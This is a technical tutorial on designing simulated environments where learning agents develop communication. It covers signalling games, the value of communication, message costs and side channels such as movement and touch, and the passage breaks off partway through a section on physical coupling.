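# Designing simulated environments in which learning agents need to communicate

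## Agents, signals and rewards: the basic setting

Emergent communication is signalling that develops among learning agents whose symbols have no meaning at the start. A researcher builds a simulated world, puts two or more learning programs (the agents) into it, gives them a channel that carries symbols, and rewards them for completing a task, without telling them what any symbol means. If one agent comes to send symbol 4 when it sees a red block and symbol 7 when it sees a blue one, and its partner comes to act on the difference, the pair has worked out a code. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) gives two reasons for studying this: the conditions under which artificial agents develop a language may shed light on how human language evolved, and networks that can solve problems by communicating with each other and with people should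 be more useful in everyday life. Much of what happens in the channel depends on how the researcher designs the world.

### Learning from reward

Most of these agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. At each time step an agent receives an observation, picks an action and gets a number, the reward. Its policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that turns what it has observed into a probability for each action; in recent work the policy is nearly always a neural network. Without being shown the right action, the agent tries to maximise its return, $r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$, where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Value-based methods such as Q-learning estimate the expected return from each action and mostly pick the action with the highest estimate, occasionally trying a random one. Policy-gradient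 methods adjust the policy's probabilities directly. REINFORCE, the simplest of them, lets the agent act, then makes the actions it took more probable in proportion to the return. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, call it by far the most popular method in deep-learning work on emergent communication.

### A team in which nobody sees everything

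The standard model of a cooperating team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Amato (2024), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, builds it from these parts:

- $n$ agents, and a state $s$, the full true condition of the world at a given moment;
- an action $a_i$ for each agent $i$, which together make the joint action $\mathbf{a}$;
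- a transition function $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$, the probability that the world moves from $s$ to $s'$ when the team does $\mathbf{a}$;
- an observation $o_i$ for each agent, with a function $O$ that fixes how likely each observation is in each state;
- a reward $R(s, \mathbf{a})$, a single number that all the agents share;
- a horizon (how many steps the task lasts) and a discount factor $\gamma$.

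A simple environment has two agents and two closed doors, one of which hides a prize. Agent 1 sees the prize's location through a camera but cannot move. Agent 2 stands in front of the doors but cannot see behind them. The state is the prize's location. Agent 1's observation $o_1$ reveals the state, while agent 2's observation $o_2$ is the same in both states. Both agents receive a reward of 1 if agent 2 opens the door that hides the prize.

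Each agent remembers its own history $h_i$, the actions it has taken and the observations it has received, and chooses by its own policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$. The team's joint policy is therefore a product:

$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i).$$

Because of that product, agent 2's choice can depend only on $h_2$, which is the same wherever the prize is, so agent 2 finds the prize half the time however long it trains. Amato illustrates how tight this restriction is in general. For four agents with four actions and five possible observations each, over ten steps, there are about $10^{23{,}500{,}000}$ deterministic decentralised joint policies. If every agent could act on what all of them had seen, there would be about $10^{2.2 \times 10^{28}}$. Nearly all of these additional policies are open only to a team that pools its knowledge.

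A channel lets agents share some of their private information. In *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Assael and colleagues, 2016), every agent chooses two things at each step: an environment action $a_i$, which changes the world, and a message $m_i$, which the other agents observe and which has no direct effect on the world or the reward. The policy becomes $\pi_i(a_i, m_i \mid h_i)$, and the messages an agent receives join its history. This still fits within the Dec-POMDP because, as Amato points out, messages can always be added to the sets of actions and observations. Formally, a message is an action that affects only what other agents observe. Amato also notes that if messages are instant, noiseless and carry no penalty, sharing every observation at every step is optimal, and the team can then act like a single agent that has all the observations.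 A narrow channel prevents this, so the agents have to learn what to send.

Foerster and colleagues note that agents have an incentive to communicate only when there are several of them and each sees only part of the state. Even then, whether a message is useful depends on the task.

Game theorists call this kind of channel cheap talk, meaning that messages carry no penalty and affect rewards only through what the listener does. Lowe and colleagues write the penalty for sending a message as $r_c$ and define cheap talk as the case $r_c = 0$. Some well-known environments include a small penalty. In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations*, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) apply one to each utterance to loosely represent the effort of making a sound.

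### Lewis's game and the reference game

The two doors are a version of a game that the philosopher David Lewis set out in his 1969 book *Convention*. Bruner, O'Connor and colleagues, in *David Lewis in the Lab*, describe it in three stages. Chance picks a state of the world. A sender observes the state and sends a signal. A receiver sees only the signal and guesses the state. The sender and receiver both earn a payoff if the guess is right.

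With two states and two signals, each player has four possible rules, which makes sixteen pairs of rules. Two pairs succeed every time. In one, the sender uses A for left and B for right and the receiver interprets them that way, and in the other the signals are swapped. Lewis called these signalling systems. In two other pairs, the receiver has the sender's code backwards and every guess is wrong. In the remaining twelve, the sender always sends the same signal, the receiver always makes the same guess, or both, and the players succeed half the time if the states are equally likely. Some of these twelve pairs are stable. If the sender always sends A and the receiver always guesses left, neither can gain by changing alone. Game theorists call that a pooling equilibrium. If one state occurs nine times in ten, a receiver who ignores every signal and always guesses that state is right nine times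 in ten, so the players have little to gain from communicating.

Lewis attributed people's ability to settle on a signalling system to their rationality, their common knowledge and the salience of some options. Players may instead settle on one by repeating the game and adjusting to what worked, an explanation that matters more for machines. Bruner and colleagues tested this with university students, in sessions where a computer randomly re-paired six senders and six receivers each round. The groups quickly developed conventions when the game had two equally likely states, but did so less reliably with three states or when one of two states was more likely.

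In a reference game, the listener guesses by picking an object. Suppose the objects are a circle and a square and the symbols are A and B. Before any learning, the speaker sends A or B with probability 0.5 whatever the target is, and the listener picks either object with probability 0.5 whichever symbol it receives. In this round the target is the circle. The speaker is given the target and happens to send A. The listener sees both objects in shuffled order, so their position does not reveal the target, and happens to pick the circle. Both agents receive a reward of 1.

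REINFORCE now makes the speaker more likely to send A for the circle, and the listener more likely to choose the circle on hearing A. Suppose both probabilities rise to 0.6. When the circle is the target, the pair now succeeds with probability $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 0.56$. When the square is the target, the probability drops to 0.45, because the listener is now more likely to choose the circle when it hears A. The average over both targets is 0.505, barely better than chance. But for the square, A now succeeds with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.5, so later updates will tend to make the speaker send B for the square, and a code starts to form. If the speaker had happened to send B in that first lucky round, the pair would have drifted towards the opposite code.

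The deep-learning version that Lazaridou and Baroni describe works the same way with photographs. The speaker sees two pictures drawn from about 500 categories, with one marked as the target, and sends a single symbol. The listener gets the symbol and the same two pictures in random order. Communicating is the whole task in such games, and further problems arise when agents also move and act in a world.

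### Channels, networks and partners

One design choice in nearly every experiment is whether messages are discrete symbols or continuous vectors. Foerster and colleagues built a method for each. In reinforced inter-agent learning (RIAL), agents send discrete symbols and each learns from the reward alone, as in the round above. In differentiable inter-agent learning (DIAL), the speaker's network passes a real number into the listener's network during training, so the listener's error flows back through the channel and indicates how the message should have differed. DIAL therefore depends much less on luck than RIAL. After training, the program rounds each message to a discrete one. Lazaridou and Baroni object that a continuous channel effectively merges the agents into one large network with access to its own internal states, and that a discrete bottleneck is what makes a simulation genuinely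 multi-agent.

Another choice is whether the agents share a network. With shared parameters, all agents run copies of one network and differ only in their observations, memories and an index number that tells each copy which agent it is. This reduces the number of parameters to learn. Mordatch and Abbeel give all their agents one policy. Van Eecke and Beuls (2020), in *Re-conceptualising the Language Game Paradigm in the Framework of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, object that agents under this sort of central control are not autonomous and have difficulty talking to anyone outside it.

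A standard test of that difficulty compares self-play, in which an agent plays with a copy of itself or with the partner it trained with, and cross-play, in which it plays with agents from separate training. *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026) defines both scores formally. The self-play score of a joint policy is its expected return when every agent plays its own part of that policy. The cross-play score is the expected return of a team made up of one part from each of several independently trained joint policies, averaged over who fills which seat. When the runs use the same algorithm and differ only in their random seeds, the paper calls this "inter-seed cross-play", whereas *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) calls it simply "cross-play".

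Nothing favours one perfect code over another, so a speaker and a listener from different pairs may not understand each other. Suppose two pairs each learn a perfect code for $n$ objects with $n$ symbols, and every such code is equally likely. A speaker from one pair and a listener from the other will agree on one object on average, so they succeed with probability $1/n$, the same as guessing.

*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the same problem without any messages. Two strangers each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers give a reward of 1 and the tenth gives 0.9. Agents that train together settle on one of the nine and score 1, but agents that trained apart and choose among the nine match about one time in nine. The sensible choice with a stranger is the 0.9 lever, which self-play would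 never select. In the more complex kitchen game Overcooked V2, Chirra and colleagues report self-play agents that score 172 on one layout with their own partners and 36 with agents from other runs.

### Signalling and listening

A code needs a speaker whose messages carry something and a listener who uses them, and Lowe and colleagues define the two halves separately. An agent shows positive signalling if its sequence of messages is statistically dependent on its observations or on its actions. An agent shows positive listening if there is some message $m$ from another agent for which

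$$\lVert \pi(o, \mathbf{0}) - \pi(o, m) \rVert_\tau > 0,$$

where $\mathbf{0}$ is a blank message and the distance compares the courses of action the agent would be expected to follow in the two cases. In plain words, the message changes what the listener does.

Lowe and colleagues acknowledge that the definitions are loose enough for most agents with a channel to meet them to some degree, so it is more useful to ask how much of each an agent shows. One can also occur without the other. In Lewis's game, a sender that uses A for left and B for right is signalling positively even if the receiver guesses left every time. Lowe and colleagues trained agents that behaved much like this. Their messages gave information about their own next moves but had no effect on the other agents.

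### Where the field came from

Lewis's game gave the subject its basic form, and for decades researchers explored it with small simulations and largely hand-built agents. In a 1998 simulation by Batali, cited by Lazaridou and Baroni, one network turned bits representing a simple phrase, such as "you smile", into a string of characters, and another network had to recover the phrase. Batali tested whether the strings would mirror the grammar of the phrases and found that they did.

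Luc Steels's language games, which Van Eecke and Beuls trace to 1995, added a population of agents. In each game, the experimenter picks a speaker and a hearer and puts them in a scene where the speaker must refer to something. After each attempt, the speaker tells the hearer how it went, and both strengthen the words that worked and weaken those that failed. Over many games, the population converges on a shared vocabulary, although each agent sees only its own conversations. Later language-game experiments studied concepts such as colours and spatial relations, and then grammar.

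Deep learning reached this field in 2016, when Foerster and colleagues trained networks to invent protocols for riddles and for tasks with raw images as input. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, places the surge of interest between 2016 and 2018. The newer agents needed far less hand-building than Steels's, so the task and the world determined more of the outcome.

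The guiding idea for this work comes from *A Paradigm for Situated and Goal-Driven Language Learning* (Gauthier and Mordatch, 2016), which argues that language is one tool among several for reaching goals, and that an agent understands a language only if it can use it to reach them. In that paper, the learner, or child, acquires an existing language from a "parent" agent that already speaks it and cooperates only when the child asks in words. Mordatch and Abbeel extended the idea to invented languages, writing that if communication is to arise from first principles, "it must form out of necessity". Agents without a language have no parent to copy, so on this view the designer must build the need to communicate into the environment.

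The rival aim is to train a network to imitate human text. Mordatch and Abbeel accept that imitation captures the structure of language but argue that it cannot teach a network why language exists. Lazaridou and Baroni pointed to the poor quality of chatbots in 2020, but that evidence is now out of date. When Chirra and colleagues had language models write Overcooked V2 policies as program code, the best of these programs beat every specially trained agent at working with unfamiliar partners on all six layouts.

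## When a message is worth sending

Mordatch and Abbeel's remark that communication must form out of necessity can be turned into a number. Take the best expected reward a team can reach with a given channel and subtract the best it can reach without one. The difference is the value of communication:

$$\text{VoC} = \max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J(\pi) \; - \; \max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} J(\pi).$$

The value of a channel $C$ is $\max_{\pi \in \Pi_C} J(\pi) - \max_{\pi \in \Pi_0} J(\pi)$, where $J(\pi)$ is the expected return of a joint policy, $\Pi_C$ is the set of joint policies available to a team with the channel, and $\Pi_0$ is the set available to a team without one. If messages carry no penalty, this value is never negative, because a team can always ignore its channel. Both maxima are properties of the environment, so in a small world a designer can calculate the value before training any agents,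 though trained agents may fall short of either maximum.

### Four doors

A goal lies behind one of four doors, each equally likely. The speaker sees which door it is. The listener sees only the doors and opens one, and the team earns 1 if the goal is there. Without communication, the team earns 1/4 on average. If the speaker can send one of $k$ symbols, the listener can respond in at most $k$ different ways, and so can be right for at most $k$ of the four goal positions. The team can therefore average 1/2 with two symbols, 3/4 with three and 1 with four. Communication raises the average reward by up to 3/4, and a fifth symbol adds nothing.

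Suppose the listener can take a safe payment of 0.6 instead of opening a door. A silent team now earns 0.6. Using two symbols to name two doors would earn only 0.5. The best two-symbol code uses one symbol for door 1 and the other for "take the safe payment", and earns $\tfrac14 \times 1 + \tfrac34 \times 0.6 = 0.7$. The two-symbol channel is therefore worth 0.1, down from 0.25, and a four-symbol channel is worth 0.4.

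The safe payment also changed what the symbols mean. The channel and the speaker's view are the same, but the better code now uses one symbol for three doors. If the safe payment rises to 1, the channel is worth nothing at any width.

### Two conditions for a useful report

Suppose the speaker observes $x$, the listener observes $y$, and only the listener acts. Let $Q(x, y, a)$ be the expected reward of action $a$ given both observations. A silent listener has to pick one action to cover every $x$ that might accompany its own $y$. A listener who hears a full report picks after learning $x$:

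$$V_{\text{silent}} = \mathbb{E}_y \max_a \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y}\, Q(x,y,a), \qquad V_{\text{report}} = \mathbb{E}_y \, \mathbb{E}_{x \mid y} \max_a Q(x,y,a).$$

Choosing after learning $x$ can never be worse than choosing before. The two values are equal exactly when, for each $y$, a single action is best for every $x$ that can occur with it. A report therefore has value only if:

- the speaker knows something that the listener does not (if $y$ already reveals $x$, there is nothing left to average over);
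- that knowledge changes the listener's best action.

When both conditions hold, even two symbols help the team if sending them carries no penalty. The sender can use A for one $x$ where the choice made without a message is wrong, and B for every other $x$.

A speaker can have private knowledge that doesn't change any decision. If it sees the colour of the prize as well as the door, reporting the colour is worth nothing, although a code for colours could still appear in training because sending messages carries no penalty. A less obvious case is a faulty camera that points to the right door half the time and to one of the other three otherwise. Its report doubles the listener's chance of finding the goal from 1/4 to 1/2. That is worth 1/4 in the original game but nothing in the game with the safe payment. There, following the report has an expected payoff of 0.5, so the listener should take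 the safe 0.6 with or without it.

Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, apply the same idea to single messages, scoring each by how much it raises the listener's best estimated return compared with a blank. In the two-symbol game with the safe payment, "door 1" scores $1 - 0.6 = 0.4$ and the other symbol scores 0. Since "door 1" comes up a quarter of the time, the average is the 0.1 found above. Amoh and colleagues use the score as a training signal and object to methods that reward messages for carrying as much information as possible about what the speaker saw. Such methods would reward a message about the prize's colour as readily as one about its location.

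A channel is worth less when the listener can get the same information without it. If the listener in the original game sees the goal with probability $p$, a silent team earns $p + (1-p)/4$ and a team with four symbols still earns 1, so the value of the channel falls to $0.75(1-p)$. Being able to watch the speaker walk towards a door lowers the value in the same way.

### Messages with a price

Real messages can use bandwidth and risk revealing information to competitors, as Goldman and Zilberstein (2003) mention in *Optimizing Information Exchange in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems*. Suppose each message in the four-door game carries a penalty of $c$ and silence carries none. If the speaker reports every time, the team gains as long as $c < 0.75(1-p)$.

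The team can do better by using silence as a signal. The speaker names doors 1, 2 and 3, and sends nothing if the goal is behind door 4. A listener that hears nothing and has glimpsed nothing opens door 4. The team always finds the goal but sends a message in only three rounds out of four, so the net value is $0.75(1 - p - c)$ and the break-even price rises to $1-p$. With $p = 0.5$, it rises from 0.375 to 0.5. If the speaker can also tell whether the listener has glimpsed the goal, it can skip the messages the listener doesn't need. The net value becomes $0.75(1-p)(1-c)$, and the channel is worth using at any price below 1.

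Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009), in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication*, study what goes wrong when agents ignore what they could infer from each other's silence. They define the value of communication at a single moment as the expected reward if the agents share their local states now, minus both the penalty for communicating and the expected reward of continuing in silence. In their example, Alice goes out to buy ingredients while Bob starts cooking. If Bob assumes that Alice will never call, he should keep phoning to check on her. He does not, because he knows that she would call if something went wrong.

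In their numerical example, two agents collect data. Agent 1 is equally likely to find an item of class A or B, and agent 2's plan suits A. The team earns 12 if the finds match and 2 if they do not. When agent 1 finds a B, a message lets agent 2 change its plan and is worth $10 - C$, where $C$ is the reward deducted each time the agents communicate. Agent 2 does not know what agent 1 found. If it assumes that agent 1 will stay silent, it values asking at $5 - C$. With $C = 4$, it would ask every time, and the team would communicate twice as often as it needs to.

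The same trade-off appears in Pynadath and Tambe (2011), in *The Communicative Multiagent Team Decision Problem*, a paper first published in 2002. Their model adds to the usual team problem a set of messages for each agent and a reward for messages that is never positive. At each step the agents observe, exchange messages, update their beliefs and then act, so a message can help only through the beliefs of the agents who receive it. Pynadath and Tambe used the model to judge existing rules for when to speak. One comes from STEAM, a teamwork program that Tambe built in the 1990s. An agent that knows the team has reached a goal announces it if

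$$\tau \cdot C_{mt} > C_c,$$

where $\tau$ is the probability that some teammates have missed the fact, $C_{mt}$ is the cost of their carrying on regardless, and $C_c$ is the price of the message. In the four-door game, $\tau$ is $1-p$ and opening the wrong door costs 1, which gives the break-even price $1-p$ again.

Pynadath and Tambe's test case has two helicopters crossing enemy territory. An armed escort can destroy a radar unit hidden somewhere on the route. A transport must fly low, at half speed, until it knows that the radar is gone. The escort can announce the destruction for a penalty, and the transport may also notice it without being told. The team earns reward for each step a helicopter spends at the destination. Pynadath and Tambe varied the penalty and the transport's chance of noticing from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. For each rule, they calculated the expected loss relative to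 a rule that works out exactly whether the escort should announce the destruction when it happens.

| Rule for the escort | Average loss | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|
| Always announce | 0.161 | 1.000 |
| Never announce | 0.160 | 0.700 |
| STEAM, low cost of miscoordination | 0.063 | 0.587 |
| STEAM, medium cost of miscoordination | 0.083 | 0.587 |

Over the whole grid, the team lost about as much by always talking as by never talking. Always announcing did worst when the penalty for a message was high and the transport was likely to notice anyway, and silence did worst when the penalty was low and the transport was unlikely to notice. STEAM lost less but still made one choice for a whole setting, while the exact rule considered where the helicopters were. Even a message with a high penalty was worth sending if the transport still had a long way to go.

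Pynadath and Tambe also searched all possible policies for the best one. When the transport was likely to notice the radar's destruction, the best policy was for the escort to wait one step and check the transport's progress. The escort announced the destruction only if the transport was still flying low, a sign that it had not noticed. The best policy did only slightly better than the exact one-moment rule, by 0.011 on average and 0.120 at most.

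### Free messages and what to put in them

Pynadath and Tambe used a simulation argument to prove Amato's point that sharing every observation is optimal when messages are free. Suppose some other communication scheme, perhaps a selective or deceptive one, earns the team a reward $K$. If all agents know all observations, each can work out what its teammates would have sent under that scheme and act as though it had received those messages, so the team also earns $K$.

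They also sorted teams by what the agents can see. If every agent sees the whole state, or no agent sees anything, communication doesn't change the best reward, because no agent knows anything the others don't. Between those extremes, free messages also make planning easier. Finding the best joint policy without messages is NEXP-complete, which means that provably no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. If messages are free and the agents' combined observations reveal the state, the time is polynomial in the number of states.

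Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, first published in 2004, extended this to messages that carry a penalty. They added to the Dec-POMDP an alphabet of messages, a penalty for sending each one, and a null message with no penalty. In their running example, two robots on a grid try to meet as soon as possible. Each observes only its own coordinates, and its moves sometimes fail. They assumed that when either robot sends a message, both exchange messages. They proved that if the agents' observations together reveal the full state, and every message except the null message carries the same penalty, then no language does better than one in which agents send their observations. This is because the pooled observations already give the full state, and sending less information would not reduce the penalty.

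This holds only if every message carries the same penalty. If the penalty is larger for sending both coordinates than for sending one, a robot may do better to send one, or to send its distance from a landmark that it and its listener both know. In the four-door game, the narrow channel has much the same effect as a large penalty on detail, and the best two-symbol code already groups the doors by what the listener should do.

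Besides observations, Goldman and Zilberstein note that a message could carry a commitment that constrains the sender's future behaviour, an instruction that constrains the receiver's, or feedback. Under their assumptions, none of these can improve on exchanging observations. Once both robots know the full state, each can look up its part of the plan that the designer computed in advance, so neither needs a commitment from the other.

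### Settling who does what

That advance plan can make messages unnecessary. Suppose there are prizes behind two of the four doors and both agents can see where they are. Each agent opens one door, and the team earns 1 only if it finds both prizes. A silent team can earn 1 every time if agent 1 always opens the lower-numbered door with a prize and agent 2 opens the higher, so by the formula a channel is worth nothing here.

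If the two agents are exact copies with no index number to tell them apart, each takes the lower-numbered prize with probability 1/2. The team succeeds only when they take different prizes, which happens half the time. Communication helps if each agent first sends A or B at random and whoever sent A takes the lower prize. The symbols differ half the time, and the team then succeeds. When the symbols match, the agents have to guess, so the overall probability of success is 3/4. With $m$ symbols, it is $1 - 1/(2m)$.

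The value rises from zero to 1/4 because both maxima in the formula now run only over teams whose members follow the same rule. The two conditions still hold in a way, since each agent's random draw is private and changes its partner's best action. Index numbers, starting positions or fixed seats can all let a team settle its roles during training without communicating. A task meant to make agents negotiate therefore has to remove these differences, or make the right division of labour depend on something only one agent can see.

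Agents can also need such messages while learning, even if the trained team does not. In *Retaining Suboptimal Actions to Follow Shifting Optima in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Jo, Lee and Han (2026) train agents that remember several good joint plans, in case one that looks second-best turns out to be the best. In their small example, two agents earn 8 if both choose A, 7 if both choose B and 6 if both choose C. To explore a runner-up plan, both agents must pick the same one. If each independently picked one of the three plans with equal probability, they would agree only a third of the time. Jo and colleagues therefore let the agents communicate during training to agree on a plan. In tasks where no agent holds useful private information, they turn the messages off after training, and every agent follows the top plan. The formula compares finished policies, so it gives this channel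 a value of zero even though the channel helped the team learn.

### The coordination information gap

Amoh and colleagues try to bound the loss from silence using only what each agent can see. For agent $i$, with observation $o_i$ and best action $a_i^*$, they define the coordination information gap as

$$I_i = H(a_i^* \mid o_i) - H(a_i^* \mid s),$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, here in bits. The gap is the uncertainty about the agent's best action that its own observation leaves and the full state $s$ would remove. In the four-door game the listener's gap is 2 bits, since four doors are equally likely. The bound is

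$$V_{\text{comm}} - V_{\text{silent}} \;\ge\; \frac{\Delta_{\min}}{1-\gamma} \sum_i \frac{\max(I_i - 1,\, 0)}{\log_2 |A_i|},$$

where $|A_i|$ is the number of actions open to agent $i$ and $\Delta_{\min}$ is the least reward the team loses at a step for each agent that acts wrongly.

The proof starts from Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory that converts uncertainty about the right answer into a minimum error rate. Each error adds a loss of at least $\Delta_{\min}$, and the factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ adds up the losses over time. For four doors played once, the bound is $(2-1)/2 = 1/2$, while the true loss is 3/4. Adding the safe payment gives the listener a fifth action and lowers $\Delta_{\min}$ to 0.4, so the bound falls to about 0.17, while the true loss is 0.4.

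The result depends on several assumptions:

- Each state has one best joint action. The game with two prizes breaks this, because either agent could take either prize.
- Every wrong action has its own immediate cost, and the costs add up across agents.
- The team that communicates ends up with full information. A two-symbol channel in the four-door game gains only 1/4, less than the bound of 1/2, so the bound does not apply to an arbitrary narrow channel.

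Subtracting one bit also makes the bound uninformative in many small tasks. With two doors, the gap is 1 bit and the bound is zero, but the loss from silence is 1/2. With four doors and a listener that sees the goal half the time, the gap averages 1 bit, so the bound is again zero, but the loss is 0.375. The bound tightens as the number of choices grows. With 1,024 doors, it is 0.9 and the true loss is about 0.999.

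The step that adds up losses over time is weaker than the rest of the proof because it assumes that a wrong action's total loss is at least its immediate loss. Suppose a wrong choice loses 1 now but leaves the team in a position worth 0.9 more later. The total loss is 0.1, but under this assumption it would be at least 1. The argument holds for one-step games and for repeated rounds in which the world resets regardless of what the agents did, but it can fail when their actions affect what happens later.

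### A fair score without talking

Amoh and colleagues built a simulated hospital in which, they argue, three specialists must communicate to treat 100 patients. Each specialist sees only the risks that belong to its own specialty. The penalty for treating a patient outside that specialty is proportional to the hidden risk times the intensity of treatment, which can be 0, 1 or 2. Their proof that silence leads to a loss assumes that a silent specialist's average intensity stays above zero. But a specialist could avoid the penalty by choosing intensity 0 for every patient whose risks it cannot see. Low intensity is equivalent to the safe payment, and the loss from silence is whatever stronger treatment would have gained.

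Two specialists also incur a penalty if both treat at high intensity and their drugs interact. Amoh and colleagues write that the specialists cannot avoid this penalty without communicating their intended actions. But a rule set during training, such as reserving high intensity for one specialist, would also avoid it. Messages become useful when the hidden risks determine which specialist should treat at high intensity.

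The gap between trained teams with and without messages was still large. In the hospital, random play scored about −96, teams without messages averaged −81.6, teams with an ordinary learned channel averaged 21.0, and teams using the new method averaged 29.3. Part of the difference comes from failed training. Three of the ten runs without messages collapsed, so their average understates what a team can do without messages.

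The results were much closer on simple_spread, a standard task in which agents move to cover a set of landmarks. Teams without messages averaged −114.2, teams with the ordinary channel −118.9 and teams with the new method −110.6, while scores within each group varied by about 20 points from run to run. Teams without messages did better than teams with the new method when there were five agents, and worse when there were eight. An agent that can see the landmarks and its teammates can do a passable job alone, so even a careful comparison on such a task may find that communication adds little.

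## Getting the information without a message

Even if a speaker knows something that would change the listener's best action, a message about it can be useless because the listener can find out for itself. A side channel is any route other than messages by which an agent can learn what its partner knows. A useful message must therefore meet a third condition, that no side channel gives the listener the same information more easily.

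### Four ways around the channel

In the four-door game, a channel with four symbols is worth 3/4. Suppose the listener can now watch the speaker move. If the speaker heads for the goal and the listener must watch for $k$ steps to be sure of the door, a silent team earns $\gamma^k$ and a team with messages earns 1. The channel now only saves those $k$ steps, so it is worth $1 - \gamma^k$, or about 0.05 for five steps and $\gamma = 0.99$.

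Touch works in much the same way. Two people carrying a table through a house need few words, because the one walking backwards can feel where the other is steering. They feel it so quickly that a message would save almost no time.

A listener with memory may not need what the speaker knows. Suppose the goal stays behind the same door for ten rounds and the listener learns after each round whether it was right. It can try the doors in turn and will miss 1.5 times on average, so the channel is worth 0.15 per round instead of 0.75. If the goal follows the same sequence of doors in every episode, the listener can learn the sequence in training, and the channel is worth nothing.

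Agents that settle on a convention in training also don't need a message to know what a partner will do. In the game with two prizes, agent 1 always took the lower-numbered door, so agent 2 did not need to be told.

Hiding things from the listener stops it from watching or feeling its partner, but the listener can still follow a routine or a convention without observing anything.

### When a movement is a message

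Some side channels are a form of communication. In *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, Quinn (2001) objected that simulations of how communication began had started with a channel that had no other use. Signals and responses are useless without each other, so neither can get started unless one of them is first useful for something else.

Quinn simulated pairs of small round robots, each with two wheels and eight infrared sensors that detect objects up to about 5 cm away. Each pair had ten seconds to move 25 cm without colliding or losing sensor contact. Since the robots are round, neither can tell which way the other is facing. One has to lead and the other follow, but the design doesn't assign these roles. An evolutionary algorithm evolved the neural networks that controlled the robots, in populations of 180, for 2,000 generations. In 27 of 30 runs, the evolved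 robots solved the task.

In the run that Quinn analysed, both robots start by turning anticlockwise on the spot. The first to face its partner moves up very close and rocks back and forth. When the second robot turns to face the first, it backs away and the first follows. Quinn traced this to two rules in the network. If one front sensor stays at its maximum for three time steps in a row, the robot reverses. If the robot comes to face its partner without that happening, it moves forward and so produces the signal itself.

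The response evolved before the signal. Early robots drove in straight lines, and by about generation 100 they had learned to avoid collisions. Pairs that met head-on then got stuck, each edging forwards and back. Around generation 110, some robots began to back away from a partner that stayed close, which left the partner free to drive forward and follow. Backing away was immediately useful because it broke the deadlock. Robots benefited from coming close on purpose, as a signal, only after others had begun to back away, and the finished exchange took more than a thousand further generations to evolve.

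Biologists have a test for whether this counts as communication. The encyclopedia OECS quotes Maynard Smith and Harper's definition of a signal as an act that changes another's behaviour, evolved because of that effect, and works because the receiver's response evolved too. In *Speaking Our Minds*, Thom Scott-Phillips also requires both the action and the reaction to be adapted to their roles, as Cognition and Culture's *'Speaking Our Minds' Book Club* explains. If only the reaction is adapted, the action is a cue, and if only the action is adapted, the behaviour is coercion.

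Quinn's robots seem to pass, since the approach evolved partly because it set off the reversal. Arranz, Noble and Silverman were less sure. In *The origins of communication revisited*, they repeated the experiment with different sensors and with simple if-then rules in place of neural networks, and got much the same dance. But they expected a true signal to become more exaggerated over the generations, as animal displays do, and saw no clear sign of this. Each robot might have evolved to fit its partner's regular behaviour without any signalling, much as a body clock fits a 24-hour day. The researchers added sensor noise and internal memory to encourage exaggeration, but the results were inconclusive.

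For learning agents, a practical version of the test is whether the speaker would move the same way if the listener were blind. A speaker that walks to the goal because it must open the door itself gives only a cue. In the four-door game, the speaker benefits from walking only through its effect on the listener's choice, so if it learns to walk to the right door, it is using walking to communicate. This complicates the silent baseline, because agents that can see each other may communicate by other means when their symbols are removed, as Mordatch and Abbeel's agents did by pointing.

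Movement is usually a worse way to communicate than symbols. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, gives two reasons. An observer has to work out whether a partner's move was meant as a message to it or was just part of the task, and a move that has to both communicate and advance the task may serve the task less well.

### Chasing without talking

Grupen, Lee and Selman (2021), in *Multi-Agent Curricula and Emergent Implicit Signaling*, studied how much teammates can do just by watching each other move. Three pursuers with no message channel chase an evader in a flat world whose edges wrap around, and the evader runs toward the widest gap between them. The pursuers earn a reward of 50 for a capture and lose 0.1 at each step without one. If they are no faster than the evader, chasing it in a straight line fails and they have to surround it.

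Untrained pursuers almost never catch a faster evader, so they get almost no reward to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore started them at 1.2 times the evader's speed, steered them towards it at first, and then slowed them down in stages. Pursuers that could see each other still caught the evader when moving at half its speed. Pursuers with the same training that could see only themselves and the evader failed once their speed dropped to 0.8 times the evader's. They had settled on fixed roles, with each always closing in from the same angle. These roles worked well enough at equal speeds but left the pursuers unable to adjust to each other during the chase. The difference between the two teams directly measures how much the side channel of seeing each other helped.

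Grupen and colleagues also estimated how much one pursuer's action reveals about another's next action. The estimate reached 0.375 bits per step for the sighted pursuers and at most 0.15 for the other methods. This is weaker evidence than the capture rates, because even pursuers programmed to ignore each other scored slightly higher as they slowed down. All three were reacting to the same evader, and their paths happened to form triangles around it. Grupen and colleagues call this "phantom coordination".

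### Two bits in three arenas

*Emergence, Not Bandwidth* (Chauhan and Bera, 2026) is the most direct study of touch as a side channel. It compares three simulated robot tasks that differ in physical coupling, meaning how strongly the agents' bodies act on each other. In each task, one agent sees a hidden variable with four equally likely values, and the other must act on its value.

- With no coupling, a flying observer sees which of four sectors holds a goal, and a ground vehicle has to drive there. The vehicle cannot sense the goal from more than 0.7 m away.
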